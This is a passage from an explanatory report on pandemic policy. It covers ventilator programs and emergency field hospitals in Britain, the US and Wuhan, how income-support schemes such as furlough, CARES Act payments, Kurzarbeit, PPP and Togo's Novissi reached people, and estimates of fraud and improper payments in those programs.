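Doctors also became more reluctant to use ventilators. Ventilating a patient usually requires sedation and a tube in the windpipe, and COVID-19 patients often needed support for weeks. The chair of Parliament's Public Accounts Committee (2020) recalled that October that ventilators had at first seemed to be one of the main treatments. Many hospitals used them early for fear that patients would suddenly get worse. During the spring, more doctors tried continuous positive airway pressure (CPAP), which delivers oxygen under pressure through a tight mask or hood,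 before using a ventilator. A British trial, RECOVERY-RS, later found that 36 percent of patients on CPAP needed a tube or died within 30 days, compared with 44 percent on ordinary oxygen.

This change explains little of the fall in the forecasts, most of which had happened by 8 April, but it did make a reserve of 30,000 ventilators less useful than it had seemed in March. Doctors still disagreed that summer about how long to wait before using a ventilator.

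### The Ventilator Challenge

The Cabinet Office launched the Ventilator Challenge on 13 March to get more ventilators from British industry. It chose both to expand production of existing models and to develop new ones, because new designs might fail and existing ones needed parts that were in demand worldwide. Ramani Moonesinghe, the health service's clinical director for critical care, wrote the specification with her husband, an engineer, in one working day, according to Hallett.

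More than 5,000 offers of help came in. A panel of doctors, regulators and officials narrowed them down, and the Cabinet Office supported 17 participants. It paid their reasonable costs and let them order parts and prepare factories before anyone knew whether their machines would pass the tests. Governments took the same approach to vaccines, backing several candidates and spending money before they knew which would work.

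The most productive participant was Penlon, a small company that normally made 40 to 50 machines a month. It proposed a simplified version of its existing anesthesia ventilator. Ford, Airbus, Siemens, the McLaren racing team and others helped it set up production lines and find the 582 different components in each machine. Penlon sent out its first ventilators on 13 April, four weeks after the prime minister's appeal to industry. By early July it had made about 11,700, which would have taken about 20 years at its old pace.

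The Cabinet Office's other orders also went to existing products, from Smiths Medical and Breas Medical. None of the nine entirely new designs it supported won an order through the Challenge. The health department did order up to 10,000 units of one of them, a CPAP device from University College London and Mercedes, but the engineers who designed it had worked from an older device.

Teams with new designs had to do much more in the same few weeks. Regulators estimated that approval normally takes 18 to 24 months, and the manufacturer Draeger said that going from concept to sale takes five to seven years. The specification also kept changing. The first version described a very basic machine for keeping people alive, but by 10 April doctors wanted one that could also handle secretions in the lungs and help patients start breathing on their own again. Derek Hill, who had advised some of the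 teams without pay, told the Science Media Centre that the novel designs came from people who were "very talented, but inexperienced in ventilators".

The Cabinet Office believed that five of the machines it dropped, three of them entirely new designs, could have met the standard with more time. It stopped supporting them because it no longer needed them. The Challenge is therefore good evidence that adapting an existing machine was faster, but weaker evidence that the new designs would have failed.

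The Cabinet Office eventually wrote off £143.1 million on designs and parts that it did not keep or put into production, according to Hallett. In September 2020 the National Audit Office had estimated the cost of the unbought designs, parts and factory capacity at £113 million. Even with that sum included, the Challenge's ventilators cost an average of £18,300 each, compared with £22,300 for those the health department bought, mostly from abroad. The larger write-off would raise the Challenge's average to about £20,000. The machines differed too much for an exact comparison, but backing several designs does not seem to have been an expensive way to get ventilators.

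Buying abroad also carried risks. In March the health department paid about £9,000 each for 1,000 Chinese VG70 ventilators. In early April it paid about £50,000 each for 2,700 more, although the later price included transport. It also bought 750 cheap ventilators designed for ambulances and sent some to intensive care units. One consultant warned that they could lead to "significant patient harm, including death", and the department withdrew them on 19 April. Britain missed the EU's joint purchase because the invitation went to old email addresses, but the first EU orders did not arrive until July.

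### American ventilator orders

The United States also got many of its ventilators by adapting an existing model. By commonly reported figures, General Motors delivered 30,000 by the end of August under a $489 million contract, building a simplified version of a machine made by Ventec, a small company near Seattle. On 27 March the president had invoked the Defense Production Act, later used to give vaccine suppliers' orders priority, to make General Motors accept federal contracts. But the two companies were already working together, so the law probably did more to give the government priority as a buyer than to start production.

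The federal government ordered close to 190,000 ventilators in all, for nearly $3 billion. New York's governor had asked for 30,000 for his state, but the state had about 5,000 patients in intensive care at its April peak. By late summer the federal health department was canceling orders, including most of a 43,000-machine order from Philips.

### London's Nightingale hospital

England named its emergency hospitals after Florence Nightingale. The largest, in the ExCeL exhibition center in east London, was planned to have 500 intensive care beds, with room for 3,500 more. In January 2020, England had only 4,123 adult critical care beds, and 83 percent of them were occupied, according to *The Wider Impacts of the Coronavirus Pandemic on the NHS*.

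*Challenges in building and running a 4,000-bed COVID-19 intensive care unit* (Kiernan, 2023) describes a building with no oxygen line, little water and almost no drainage. Soldiers, clinicians and managers still built the hospital in nine days, according to *Lessons in cognitive unloading, skills mixing, flattened hierarchy and organisational agility*. The project went from first concept to first patient in 14 days.

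The hospital then treated very few people. The usual figure for the first wave is 54 patients, but the health service's daily returns show 66 occupied beds at the peak, according to *Hospital bed capacity and usage across secondary healthcare providers in England*. These figures can't both be right, but both are far below 4,000. The seven Nightingales together provided 618 patient-days of ventilation for COVID-19, about as much as the whole health service provided every five hours on 14 April.

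The admission rule at London's Nightingale kept patient numbers low. The hospital took patients who were already on a ventilator and stable, so that ordinary hospitals could concentrate on the unstable ones, according to *Escalation and de-escalation of the radiology response to COVID-19*. This was sensible for a building without a full hospital around it. But another hospital had to admit and stabilize every patient first, and if it had a free bed, it had little reason to then move a critically ill person across the city.

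Ordinary hospitals also made much more room than the Nightingales did, mainly by canceling planned operations. *Adapting hospital capacity to meet changing demands during the COVID-19 pandemic* estimates that this cut occupancy by 41 percent on general wards and 30 percent in critical care. The reduction on general wards alone amounts to more than 35,000 beds, compared with about 8,000 added by the field hospitals. Because patients went without their planned operations to make this room, the empty Nightingales do not show that England had hospital care to spare.

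### New York and Wuhan

The US Army Corps of Engineers and local authorities converted convention centers across the country, and the Navy sent two hospital ships, the *Comfort* to New York and the *Mercy* to Los Angeles. The table uses commonly reported figures for patients treated in the first wave.

| Site | Planned beds | Patients | Intended patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| London Nightingale | 4,000 | About 54 | Stable patients on ventilators |
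| Javits Center, New York | About 2,500 | About 1,100 | At first people without COVID-19, then mainly milder or recovering cases |
| *Comfort*, New York | 1,000 | About 180 | At first people without COVID-19, then both |
| *Mercy*, Los Angeles | 1,000 | 77 | People without COVID-19 |
| McCormick Place, Chicago | 3,000 | 38 | Milder COVID-19 cases |
| 16 shelter hospitals, Wuhan | About 13,000 | About 12,000 | Mild and moderate COVID-19 cases |

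The Navy hospital ship *Comfort* reached New York on 30 March, when some of the city's hospitals were overwhelmed, but three days later it had only about 20 patients. The Navy excluded people with COVID-19, to keep the virus off the ship, and people with dozens of other conditions. Ambulances could not take patients there directly. Patients first had to go to a city hospital and test negative for the virus. But the lockdown had reduced accidents and other emergencies, and the hospitals mostly needed help with COVID-19. The ship began to accept COVID-19 patients on 6 April, after halving its beds to keep people apart.

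Wuhan opened its first shelter hospitals on 5 February in a stadium and exhibition halls. Until then, many people with mild symptoms had been waiting at home, where they could infect their families. The shelters took people with confirmed infections who could walk and did not need intensive care, and moved those who got worse to ordinary hospitals. Most patients needed isolation, monitoring and basic treatment, so a small medical team could look after many of them. China also sent more than 40,000 health workers from elsewhere in the country to Wuhan and the rest of Hubei province. Britain and the United States could not move staff between regions on the same scale because the virus was spreading in many regions at once.

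The shelters filled because they accepted the most common kind of patient and because the authorities required people with mild infections to leave home. High occupancy alone does not show that the shelters slowed the epidemic, since Wuhan was also under a strict lockdown. The shelters closed by 10 March, when there were few new cases.

### Spare capacity as insurance

Defenders of the unused equipment compare it to insurance, which can be worth buying even if the house never burns down. The comparison works only if the capacity costs less than the chance of needing it multiplied by the loss it would prevent.

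Britain's two ventilator programs cost £569 million. The forecast of 24 March implied a shortage of about 10,000 ventilators in England. A rough estimate of the loss from such a shortage assumes that one patient would miss out for each missing machine, that half of these patients would have survived with one, and that each survivor would have gained 10 healthy years. At £60,000 a year, a value common in British government appraisals at the time, the loss would be 10,000 × 0.5 × 10 × £60,000, or £3 billion. On these assumptions, the programs were worth their cost if the chance of needing them was above 569/3,000, or about 19 percent. They were a reasonable bet in mid-March, before anyone knew whether social distancing would work.

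But ventilators bought as insurance had to arrive before they were needed, and only about 600 new machines had arrived by the April peak. By the same calculation, those machines could have prevented a loss of £180 million, less than a third of the cost. The purchases therefore made sense mainly as protection against later waves. In January 2021, at the worst point of the next wave, about 4,000 patients in the United Kingdom were on ventilators, less than half the number of machines the country had owned before the pandemic.

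The equipment kept some value as a reserve. According to a document published by the UK Parliament, it is expected to reduce the need for emergency buying in future. But a reserve needs maintenance. When the US government opened its stockpile in 2020, more than 2,000 ventilators reportedly did not work because a maintenance contract had lapsed.

### Would the beds have worked without nurses?

The £3 billion estimate assumes that there would have been enough staff to operate the ventilators. *The J-IDEA Pandemic Planner* estimates that England had 3,939 full-time-equivalent critical care nurses before the pandemic, slightly fewer than its critical care beds. The usual British standard was one nurse per ventilated patient, but there would have been one for every four or five with 17,500 ventilated patients, and one for every 23 with 90,000. Because nurses work in shifts, each nurse on duty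 would have had even more patients than these ratios suggest.

Hospitals could stretch their nurses by having other staff work under them, as London's Nightingale planned to do. But field hospitals brought no additional staff. According to press reports, the Nightingale was nearly empty in April 2020 when it turned away about 50 patients, some 30 of them because it had too few nurses. If staff shortages had allowed England to use only a quarter of the extra ventilators, they could have prevented a loss of only £750 million. To justify their cost, the chance of needing them would then have had to be 76 percent instead of 19 percent.

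Emergency capacity could stand empty because patients didn't need it or because they couldn't use it. One way to tell is to check whether other hospitals were full at the time. In England, 43 percent of ventilator beds were free at the peak, so most of the new ventilators were idle because demand had fallen. The *Comfort* was nearly empty while New York's hospitals were overflowing, so its admission rules made it unusable for the patients who needed it. London's Nightingale had both problems. Few patients needed it in April 2020, and it could not have cared for close to 4,000 if that many had needed it.

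In her statement on the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 3 Report*, which covers the health services, Hallett said of the pandemic as a whole that "we coped, but only just". The report's *‘In Brief’ summary* calls for plans to expand beds, space, equipment and staffing. Staff are the hardest of these to add in a crisis, because a factory can start making ventilators within weeks but a critical care nurse needs years of training and experience.

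## Income support: existing payment systems and new programs

In March 2020 governments closed shops, restaurants and offices, and then had to replace the incomes of tens of millions of people. Lawmakers agreed to this very quickly, and governments could borrow the money in days. How soon the money arrived depended largely on which records and payment systems a government could use.

### Two relief packages

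The main American relief law, the CARES Act, went from introduction to signing in eight days. By commonly reported dates, the Senate majority leader introduced it on 19 March, the Senate passed it 96 to 0 on 25 March, and the president signed it on 27 March. It was worth about $2 trillion, nearly a tenth of the country's annual output, and included direct payments to households, higher unemployment benefits and forgivable loans to small businesses.

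Britain moved faster still by announcing its main program first and legislating afterwards. On 20 March the government promised to pay 80 percent of the wages of workers whose employers put them on leave, or "furlough", up to £2,500 a month. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, was to run the scheme, and its most senior official accepted responsibility that day on verbal advice alone, according to the National Audit Office's *Implementing employment support schemes in response to the COVID-19 pandemic* (2020). The Coronavirus Act became law five days later, and the Treasury used it on 15 April to formally instruct HMRC to run the scheme.

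The early promise was useful in itself, because employers were deciding that week whether to dismiss people. But furlough and a parallel scheme for the self-employed eventually cost £96.9 billion, according to the National Audit Office's *Delivery of employment support schemes in response to the Covid-19 pandemic* (2022).

### Payments based on tax and payroll records

The CARES Act gave most American adults $1,200 and parents another $500 per child. The federal tax agency, the IRS, already had income records for most people and bank details for many who had received tax refunds. The first payments reached bank accounts on 15 April, 19 days after the act became law. In 2008 the IRS had needed about 10 weeks to start sending similar payments, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Delivery of Economic Impact Payments (EIPs)* (2020). By 2020 its workforce was a fifth smaller, but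 it could draw on its experience from 2008.

In *Economic Impact Payments*, Murphy (2021) calculated from official data that the first wave covered 45 percent of eligible recipients. The IRS and the Treasury had sent payments to 64 percent by 24 April and 89 percent by 22 May. Many of the others had to wait for paper checks, and the Treasury could send at most 7 million a week, according to Tax Notes. At that rate, the 35 million checks it had sent by early June took at least five weeks.

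Most people who received a check could have had a direct deposit. In a survey that Murphy cites, 93.5 percent of them deposited the check at a bank, so they had an account but the IRS didn't have its number. Starting in mid-May, the Treasury also sent 3.7 million prepaid cards in plain envelopes, which some people mistook for junk mail and threw away.

The second round of payments was much faster. The president signed the law on 27 December 2020, and the government sent 77 percent of the payments two days later, although the money did not reach bank accounts until 4 January. The government sent 90 percent in less than three weeks, compared with almost four months in the first round. The amounts and eligibility rules differed between the rounds, but the second was probably faster mainly because the IRS now had a list of the people it had paid in the spring.

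Britain's furlough scheme relied on payroll records. HMRC's *The Coronavirus Job Retention Scheme final evaluation* explains that employers report to HMRC every time they pay their staff, through a system called Real Time Information. So HMRC could check whether someone had been on a company's payroll before the government announced the scheme. Its IT staff built the claims service in four weeks, compared with the 18 months or so that a major project normally takes them. The service opened on 20 April, and HMRC paid 99.5 percent of claims within six working days.

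At its peak in May, the scheme covered 8.9 million jobs. That number fell to about five million by the end of July, while unemployment stayed at around 4 percent, which suggests that many people went back to work. These figures do not show how many people would have lost their jobs without the scheme, since some employers would have kept their staff anyway.

Britain's self-employed waited longer. The government announced grants for them on 26 March but did not open applications until 13 May. HMRC had only their annual tax returns, which covered profits up to April 2019, before the pandemic. Applicants had to state that the pandemic had harmed their business but didn't have to show a minimum loss. The National Audit Office later concluded that the two schemes had prevented millions of job losses but had paid billions of pounds to people whose incomes rose during the pandemic.

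### Germany's standing program

Germany already had a furlough scheme when the pandemic began, called *Kurzarbeit*, or short-time work. A company in temporary trouble cuts its employees' hours instead of dismissing them, and the federal employment agency normally replaces 60 percent of the net pay they lose, or 67 percent if they have children. The company pays this money along with their usual wages and then claims it back from the agency, so workers do not have to apply or wait for a separate payment.

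By commonly reported dates, the German parliament relaxed the rules for short-time work on 13 March 2020, and the new terms applied from 1 March. A company now qualified if a tenth of its workers had lost hours, instead of a third. About six million people were on short-time work in April, roughly four times as many as at the peak of the 2009 recession.

Rich countries usually adapted existing programs. The National Audit Office compared Britain's furlough scheme with job support in nine other countries and found that eight already had a program they could adapt. Most began paying sooner than Britain. The British Treasury had planned for financial crises but not for the economic effects of a pandemic, and it learned from German officials.

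Britain's lack of a standing program also made its scheme cruder. Until July, furloughed employees could not work at all for the employer claiming the grant, whereas a German company could keep its staff working half the week. The ban was a simple way to keep the money from companies that were operating normally, but it stopped others from doing the little business they still had.

### American unemployment insurance and the flat $600

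Unemployment insurance is one of the automatic measures that Friedman preferred, so people who lost their jobs in March 2020 could claim the regular benefit without new legislation. But many didn't receive their money for weeks or months.

Each American state runs its own unemployment system. By commonly reported figures, nearly seven million people filed new claims in the last week of March, about 10 times the previous record. Route Fifty's *Legacy tech, insufficient coordination hampered COVID relief* (2020) reported that many states' computer systems, some dating to the 1970s, crashed under the load. Ohio received 36,000 claims in January and 476,000 in April. The federal goal was to make first payments within 14 days, but nearly half of Ohio's took more than 70, according to the Pandemic Response Accountability Committee, a federal oversight body.

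The old computers also limited how Congress could design the benefit. State benefits averaged $333 a week in April 2020, far less than most people had earned. Lawmakers considered replacing each person's full wage, but the Labor Department warned that many states could not reprogram their systems to calculate individual amounts. Congress therefore added a flat $600 a week to everyone's benefit, which raised the average benefit to roughly the average American wage.

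A flat supplement that is right for the average wage is too high for people who earned less and too low for people who earned more. The **replacement rate** is the share of a person's former pay that the benefit replaces:

replacement rate = (state benefit + $600) ÷ former weekly pay

Suppose a state pays half of a worker's former wage, up to $500 a week.

| Former weekly pay | State benefit | Benefit with supplement | Replacement rate |
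|---|---|---|---|
| $400 | $200 | $800 | 200% |
| $1,000 | $500 | $1,100 | 110% |
| $2,000 | $500 | $1,100 | 55% |

Ganong, Noel and Vavra (2020), in *US Unemployment Insurance Replacement Rates During the Pandemic*, compared unemployment benefits with lost earnings, using earnings data and each state's rules. In the first version, 68 percent of unemployed workers who qualified for regular benefits could receive more than they had earned, and the median replacement rate was 134 percent. The published version raised these figures to 76 percent and 145 percent.

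Critics objected that the supplement discouraged people from returning to work and was unfair to low-paid workers who had kept their jobs, such as supermarket cashiers. Both concerns were reasonable, though the first carried less weight in April 2020, when the government wanted people to stay at home. The flat amount gave the most help, relative to earnings, to people with the smallest savings. Valletta and Yilma (2024) found that unemployment payments almost completely offset the rise in household income inequality that would otherwise have occurred in 2020 and 2021. When Congress revived the supplement in December 2020, it again chose a flat amount, $300.

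### A new program on the old systems

Regular unemployment insurance does not normally cover freelancers, ride-hailing drivers or other self-employed people. The CARES Act created Pandemic Unemployment Assistance for them and left the states to run it. Most states had begun to pay by May, according to GAO's *Pandemic Unemployment Assistance*. The first payments took an average of 38 days, according to a federal audit reported by CBS News, and 48 days in Illinois.

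States with modernized computer systems started the new programs faster, according to Route Fifty's *Labor Department IG* (2021), which also attributes the delays to staff shortages and unclear federal guidance. But even a modern system would have lacked data on freelancers' income, because states get their earnings data from employers. Most states therefore began by paying everyone the minimum benefit and planned to correct the amount later. Applicants could initially certify their own eligibility without proof of income, which made the program easy to defraud.

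### Loans through banks

The Paycheck Protection Program offered small businesses, generally those with fewer than 500 employees, loans of up to $10 million. The government would forgive a loan if the business kept employment and wages close to their earlier levels. The Small Business Administration, the federal agency in charge, could not have handled millions of applications itself, so banks took them and the government guaranteed the loans.

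Lending through banks made the Paycheck Protection Program very fast. It opened on 3 April, a week after the law, and its first $349 billion reportedly ran out in 13 days. Congress then added more money, but many banks had served their existing customers first, so the smallest firms often had to wait for the second round. Eventually 94 percent of small businesses received at least one loan, according to *The $800 Billion Paycheck Protection Program* (Autor et al., 2022).

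Autor and colleagues estimated that the Paycheck Protection Program saved between 2 million and 3 million job-years, where one job-year means one person employed for one year. Because most recipients would have kept many of their employees anyway, researchers have to compare businesses that could borrow with similar ones that could not. The first $510 billion in loans cost about $170,000 to $258,000 per job-year saved, several times what a typical small-business employee earned.

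"The $800 Billion Paycheck Protection Program" estimates that only 23 to 34 percent of the program's 2020 loan money went to workers who would otherwise have lost their jobs. The remaining $335 billion to $395 billion went to business owners, creditors, suppliers and others, according to a summary in Nonprofit Quarterly. About three quarters of the program's benefits went to the richest fifth of households.

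Defenders can argue that saving jobs was only one aim. Some of the money paid rent and debts and may have kept alive businesses that could hire again later, a benefit that a count of job-years over 14 months partly misses. But most first-time borrowers did not have to show that their sales had fallen, so a business that was doing well could borrow, pay the wages it would have paid anyway and have the loan forgiven.

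Autor and colleagues trace this to missing administrative systems. The federal government had no quick way to see which small businesses were in trouble, so it offered money to nearly all of them. The British scheme suggests the rules mattered too. Britain did not require employers to show lower sales either, but it paid only for workers who were supposed to be on leave. Its average cost of £5,887 per furloughed job is not directly comparable with the much higher American figure, because it counts every job the scheme supported, including those that would have survived without it.

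### People missing from the records

Governments could quickly pay only the people already in their records. The table shows how long each program took and whom it tended to miss.

| Program | Records or channel | Speed | People often missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| US stimulus payments | Tax returns and benefit records | 19 days from law to first deposits | Poor people who file no tax return |
| UK furlough | Payroll reports | 31 days from announcement to opening | Short-term workers between jobs |
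| UK self-employed grants | Annual tax returns | 48 days from announcement to opening | People who had just become self-employed |
| German short-time work | Employers and social insurance | Already running | Workers in "mini-jobs", which unemployment insurance does not cover |
| Pandemic Unemployment Assistance | Applicants' own statements | 38 days on average to first payment | People who could not complete a claim |
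| Paycheck Protection Program | Banks | 7 days from law to opening | Small firms without a regular lender |

In the United States, the people who most needed help were often missing from tax records, because Americans with very low incomes do not have to file a tax return. The IRS found most retired and disabled non-filers through other agencies, but an estimated 12 million people had to register with it themselves. Most had to do so online, while many public libraries were closed. By mid-to-late May, six in ten working-age adults below the poverty line said they had received a payment, compared with 78 percent of other potentially eligible adults, according to Holtzblatt's *The IRS Delivered Economic Impact Payments In Record Time*. After six months, about nine million eligible people were still waiting.

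Support schemes that relied on older records missed more people. HMRC first limited furlough to employees on a payroll by 28 February, then moved the date to 19 March, which brought in at least 200,000 more. For the self-employed, it relied on tax returns due on 31 January, so about 200,000 people who had started working for themselves since April 2019 received nothing. If the lockdown had come in the autumn, the latest returns would have been older and the scheme would have excluded more people.

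But missing data accounted for only part of the exclusion. As many as 2.9 million people in Britain could not use either scheme. About 1.6 million of them were excluded by political choice, such as self-employed people with profits above £50,000. Limits in the tax data excluded the other 1.3 million. They included 700,000 company directors who paid themselves in dividends, which HMRC could not tell apart from ordinary investment income. Some of the 2.9 million had lost no income and would not have applied.

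Congress also excluded people whom the IRS could easily have paid. Under the first law, a married couple filing jointly generally received nothing if one spouse lacked a Social Security number, even if the other was a citizen. The rules excluded about 15.4 million people in such mixed-status households, including around 5.5 million citizens and permanent residents. Congress relaxed the rule in December.

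### Togo's Novissi

Togo, a West African country of about 8.5 million people, had neither good tax records nor a register of poor households. About 90 percent of its workers were informal, such as street vendors, tailors and taxi drivers, so payroll data would have missed nearly all of them. The government still launched Novissi, a new cash program, on 8 April 2020, a week after declaring a health emergency.

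Togo's government used its voter register to find recipients for its Novissi cash transfers. The register had been updated for an election in February and covered 3.6 million of the country's roughly 3.85 million adults, according to *Togo's Novissi Cash Transfer* (Debenedetti 2021). It listed voters' occupations and where they lived, so the government could look for informal workers in areas under lockdown. The government paid them through mobile money, which lets people hold and transfer money with an ordinary phone.

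A small team in the digital economy ministry built the system in 10 days. Applicants dialed a short code on any phone and entered their name and voter card number. They also had to enter a second code printed on the card, because fraudsters could copy voters' numbers from lists still displayed at polling stations. Cina Lawson, the minister responsible, told Behsudi (2022), in *Technology-Driven Development*, that the money arrived less than two minutes after the system found someone eligible.

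The platform crashed on its first day after 3.9 million attempted registrations. The ministry and the phone companies added capacity, and within a week of the launch the program had paid about 450,000 people. Men received about $19 a month, or 30 percent of the minimum wage, and women received about $23, or 35 percent.

Novissi was new and fast, but it depended on existing records and an existing payment network. It helped that Togolese officials looked beyond the welfare and tax systems and used the voter register, which included poor people. INCLUDE (2020), a research platform on African development, pointed out that the register left out refugees and migrants. Digital payments were also difficult for people in remote areas with poor phone service. Some people could overcome the payment problem by opening a mobile money account, and Novissi had led to 170,278 new accounts by January 2021,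 according to the World Bank's *Prioritizing the poorest and most vulnerable in West Africa* (2021).

The first phase mostly served people in and around the capital, because the lockdown was strictest there. To reach poor rural areas, the government worked with academic researchers and GiveDirectly, a charity that gives people cash. They used satellite images and other data to find the poorest districts. They then surveyed a sample of phone users about their living standards and trained a model to predict those standards from patterns of phone use, such as how often people made calls. The model estimated which other phone users were poorest.

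Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning and Phone Data Can Improve Targeting of Humanitarian Aid*, found that this method missed 4 to 21 percent fewer people who should have qualified than the geographic methods the government had been considering. But it missed 9 to 35 percent more than methods that would have required a complete register of households' circumstances, which Togo did not have. The rural payments began only in November 2020, according to J-PAL, a research network that studies poverty programs, seven months after the first payments in the capital.

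Besley and Dann, economists at the London School of Economics, argue that Britain could launch furlough quickly because its government was good at raising revenue, and that countries with many informal workers have less scope to protect them. Togo reached such workers faster than Britain reached its self-employed, but it could not afford to give them much. Its Novissi program eventually paid about $34 million to more than 920,000 people, or around $37 each.

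## Fraud and improper payments in relief programs

Togo's cash program asked applicants for a code printed on their voter card, a check that took seconds. The United States and Britain held far more data about their citizens, but they paid out much of their relief on **self-certification**: applicants declared themselves eligible, and nobody checked the declaration against official records before paying. Some of the resulting fraud was unavoidable if relief was to arrive quickly, because a government that investigated every claim in April 2020 would have paid too late. But both governments also left out checks that would have caused little delay, and added them only after paying out much of the money.

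### What the estimates count

Improper payments include both honest errors and fraud, so their total is normally larger than the amount lost to fraud alone. Fraud requires deliberate deception. A loan that a failed business can't repay is a separate kind of loss and need not involve error or fraud.

Public statements often don't distinguish fraud from error. The UK government's *Covid fraud cost UK taxpayer £10.9 billion, reveals independent report* (2025) attributes the whole sum to fraud in its headline, but to "fraud and error" in its first sentence.

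Estimates of fraud depend as much on the method as on the definition. Counting only proven cases gives too low a figure because investigators never find most fraud. A computer search for warning signs covers every payment but also flags innocent people. Auditors can instead examine a sample closely and extrapolate, which works only if the sample is representative and they can recognize fraud.

### Unemployment benefits

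American states reported finding $5.3 billion in fraudulent unemployment payments from March 2020 to March 2023. GAO's *Unemployment Insurance* (2023) estimated the true amount at $100 billion to $135 billion, or 11 to 15 percent of all benefits paid. GAO compared a sample of payments with federal databases. It flagged payments to people listed as dead and those with several signs of fraud, according to The Washington Times (2023), and extrapolated to the whole program.

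The Labor Department, which oversees the state systems, objected to the sampling and said GAO's model "likely overestimates the level of fraud". But it did not deny that fraud was rampant early in the pandemic, according to Government Executive's *Pandemic unemployment fraud as high as $135B, watchdog says* (2023).

Other estimates vary much more widely. GAO had earlier estimated at least $60 billion in fraud by applying the fraud rate in regular unemployment insurance to all the pandemic programs. This assumed that Pandemic Unemployment Assistance (PUA), the program for freelancers, attracted no more fraud than regular unemployment insurance, although PUA at first required no proof of income. The Labor Department's inspector general estimated at least $191 billion, but that figure covers all improper payments, not just fraud. It came from applying a rate of 21.52 percent to $888 billion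 in benefits (Congressional Research Service, 2023).

According to a hearing of the U.S. House of Representatives, the highest figure, $400 billion, came from ID.me, a company that many states hired to verify identities. That would be almost half of all the benefits paid, and the company had a commercial interest in a high number. GAO's range is more credible because it is based on an examination of actual payments, though GAO acknowledges that nobody will know the full extent.

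### Loans to small businesses

The Small Business Administration (SBA) ran two loan programs. Banks and other lenders made the forgivable Paycheck Protection Program loans, while the SBA itself made COVID-19 disaster loans, which borrowers had to repay. In June 2023 the SBA's inspector general estimated that more than $200 billion had gone to potentially fraudulent borrowers. By commonly reported figures, this included $136 billion in disaster loans, or 33 percent of that program's lending, and $64 billion in Paycheck Protection loans, or 8 percent.

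The SBA's own estimate for both programs was $36 billion. Bailey DeVries, the official in charge of its lending, set out the objections in a formal reply to the inspector general, *Response to COVID-19 Pandemic EIDL and PPP Loan Fraud Landscape* (DeVries, 2023). According to the reply, the agency's first automated search flagged more than $400 billion, but staff cleared most of it after more than three million manual reviews. Some applicants had mistyped a company name, and others had two loans under one tax number because the SBA had issued the second to increase the first.

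DeVries also argued that people who steal money do not repay it with interest. By June 2023, borrowers had repaid or begun to repay 74 percent of disaster lending by value. Another 14 percent was not yet due, and 12 percent was due with no payment made. Even if every borrower in the last two groups had committed fraud, those groups would account for 26 percent of the money, less than the inspector general's 33 percent.

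This is good evidence that thieves did not take $136 billion, but it doesn't rule out fraud on that scale. A real business that claimed twice its actual revenue to get a larger loan committed fraud even if it later repaid. The argument also barely applies to Paycheck Protection loans, because the government forgave most of them. The inspector general counted loans that deserved investigation, while the SBA counted those it considered likely fraudulent after reviewing its own work. The losses are probably between the two figures.

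### Online lenders

Economists at the University of Texas found a way to look for suspicious Paycheck Protection loans without access to the applications. Griffin, Kruger and Mahajan (2023), in *Did FinTech Lenders Facilitate PPP Fraud?*, compared loan records with other data and used four main warning signs:

- the business was not registered
- several businesses gave the same residential address
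- the loan implied abnormally high pay per employee
- the number of jobs differed greatly from the number reported to another relief program

The third sign works because a loan normally equaled two and a half months of payroll. A company that borrowed $50,000 for three employees was claiming a monthly payroll of $20,000, or $80,000 a year for each employee. If similar businesses nearby pay $25,000 a year, the company has probably inflated its wages or left out some workers. None of the four signs proves fraud; two freelancers, for example, may legitimately share a house. But seven further measures, used as a check, pointed to the same lenders.

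The McCombs School of Business' *Uncovering COVID-19 Loan Fraud Schemes* reports that about 12 percent of Paycheck Protection Program (PPP) loans, worth $64 billion, had at least one warning sign of fraud. The rate was 23 percent for loans from financial technology companies, or fintechs, which lend mainly online. A 2021 draft of the study put the total at $76 billion, according to American Banker's *Fintechs found to be much likelier to OK suspicious PPP loans*. John Griffin, one of the researchers, told Congress that he also runs a consultancy that investigates financial fraud (Griffin 2022), so he has some professional interest in the subject.

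Lenders had little reason to check applications closely, because they earned $36.2 billion in processing fees, according to CFO Dive, and the government bore the loss if a loan was fraudulent. Nine of the 10 lenders with the highest rates of suspicious loans were fintechs, Banking Dive reported. But Square and Intuit, which also lend online, had among the lowest rates of all lenders, according to KTVZ. Square processes card payments and Intuit sells accounting software, so both already had financial data on many of their customers' businesses, which may explain why their online lending attracted less fraud.

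The timing also suggests that speed was not the main cause. Suspicious lending by fintechs was four times as high in 2021 as at the start of the program, when businesses were most desperate for money. But the SBA says that 86 percent of likely fraud in its two programs began in their first nine months, and that checks added in January 2021 saved billions. Both can be true, because the SBA's figure includes the disaster loans and most of the money went out in 2020. Still, the new checks evidently did not solve the problem at the fintechs.

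### Furlough and Bounce Back Loans

Fraud and error cost Britain an officially estimated £10.9 billion, about 3 percent of the £376 billion it spent on pandemic measures, according to *Pursuing Recoveries and Preventing Reoccurrence* (HM Treasury, 2025), the final report of Tom Hayhoe, the Covid Counter Fraud Commissioner. Employment support, mainly furlough and grants for the self-employed, accounted for £5 billion, according to a BBC report quoted in *Covid fraud under the Tories cost the taxpayer £10.9 billion* (Black, 2025). That is about 5 percent of what those schemes cost. Payroll records could be used to confirm that an employee existed, but not that the person had stopped working.

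Bounce Back Loans had weaker protection against fraud. Small businesses could borrow up to a quarter of their annual turnover, to a maximum of £50,000, from commercial lenders, and the government guaranteed the whole loan. Applicants stated their own turnover, and lenders often couldn't look it up because small companies did not have to file profit and loss accounts at Companies House, the public company register. The state-owned British Business Bank, which ran the scheme, warned on 2 May 2020 that the timetable left no room for robust controls, but ministers ordered it to proceed.

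Commercial lenders paid out £46.5 billion in this way, and the government estimates that fraud and error cost up to £2.8 billion, or 6 percent of that. The Public Sector Fraud Authority, set up in 2022, thinks the real loss is higher, because the scheme's controls often fail to detect borrowers who overstated their turnover or spent the money privately.

By September 2025, a larger share of the loans, 27 percent by value, was in arrears, in default or already covered by a government payment to the lender. Many small businesses failed, so this share is not a reliable measure of fraud, although critics sometimes treat it as one. The Future Fund, which lent to companies seeking venture capital and checked applications for signs of fraud, had a similar rate of 26 percent.

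### Comparing the rates

The table compares programs by the share of money affected. The figure for Pandemic Unemployment Assistance is a commonly reported Labor Department estimate.

| Program | Main basis for payment | Rate | What the rate counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK furlough and self-employed grants | Payroll and tax records | About 5% | Fraud and error |
| UK Bounce Back Loans | Self-certification | Up to 6% | Fraud and error, probably too low |
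| US unemployment benefits, all programs | Mixed | 11–15% | Fraud |
| US unemployment benefits, all programs | Mixed | 21.5% | Improper payments |
| Pandemic Unemployment Assistance | Self-certification at first | 35.9% | Improper payments |
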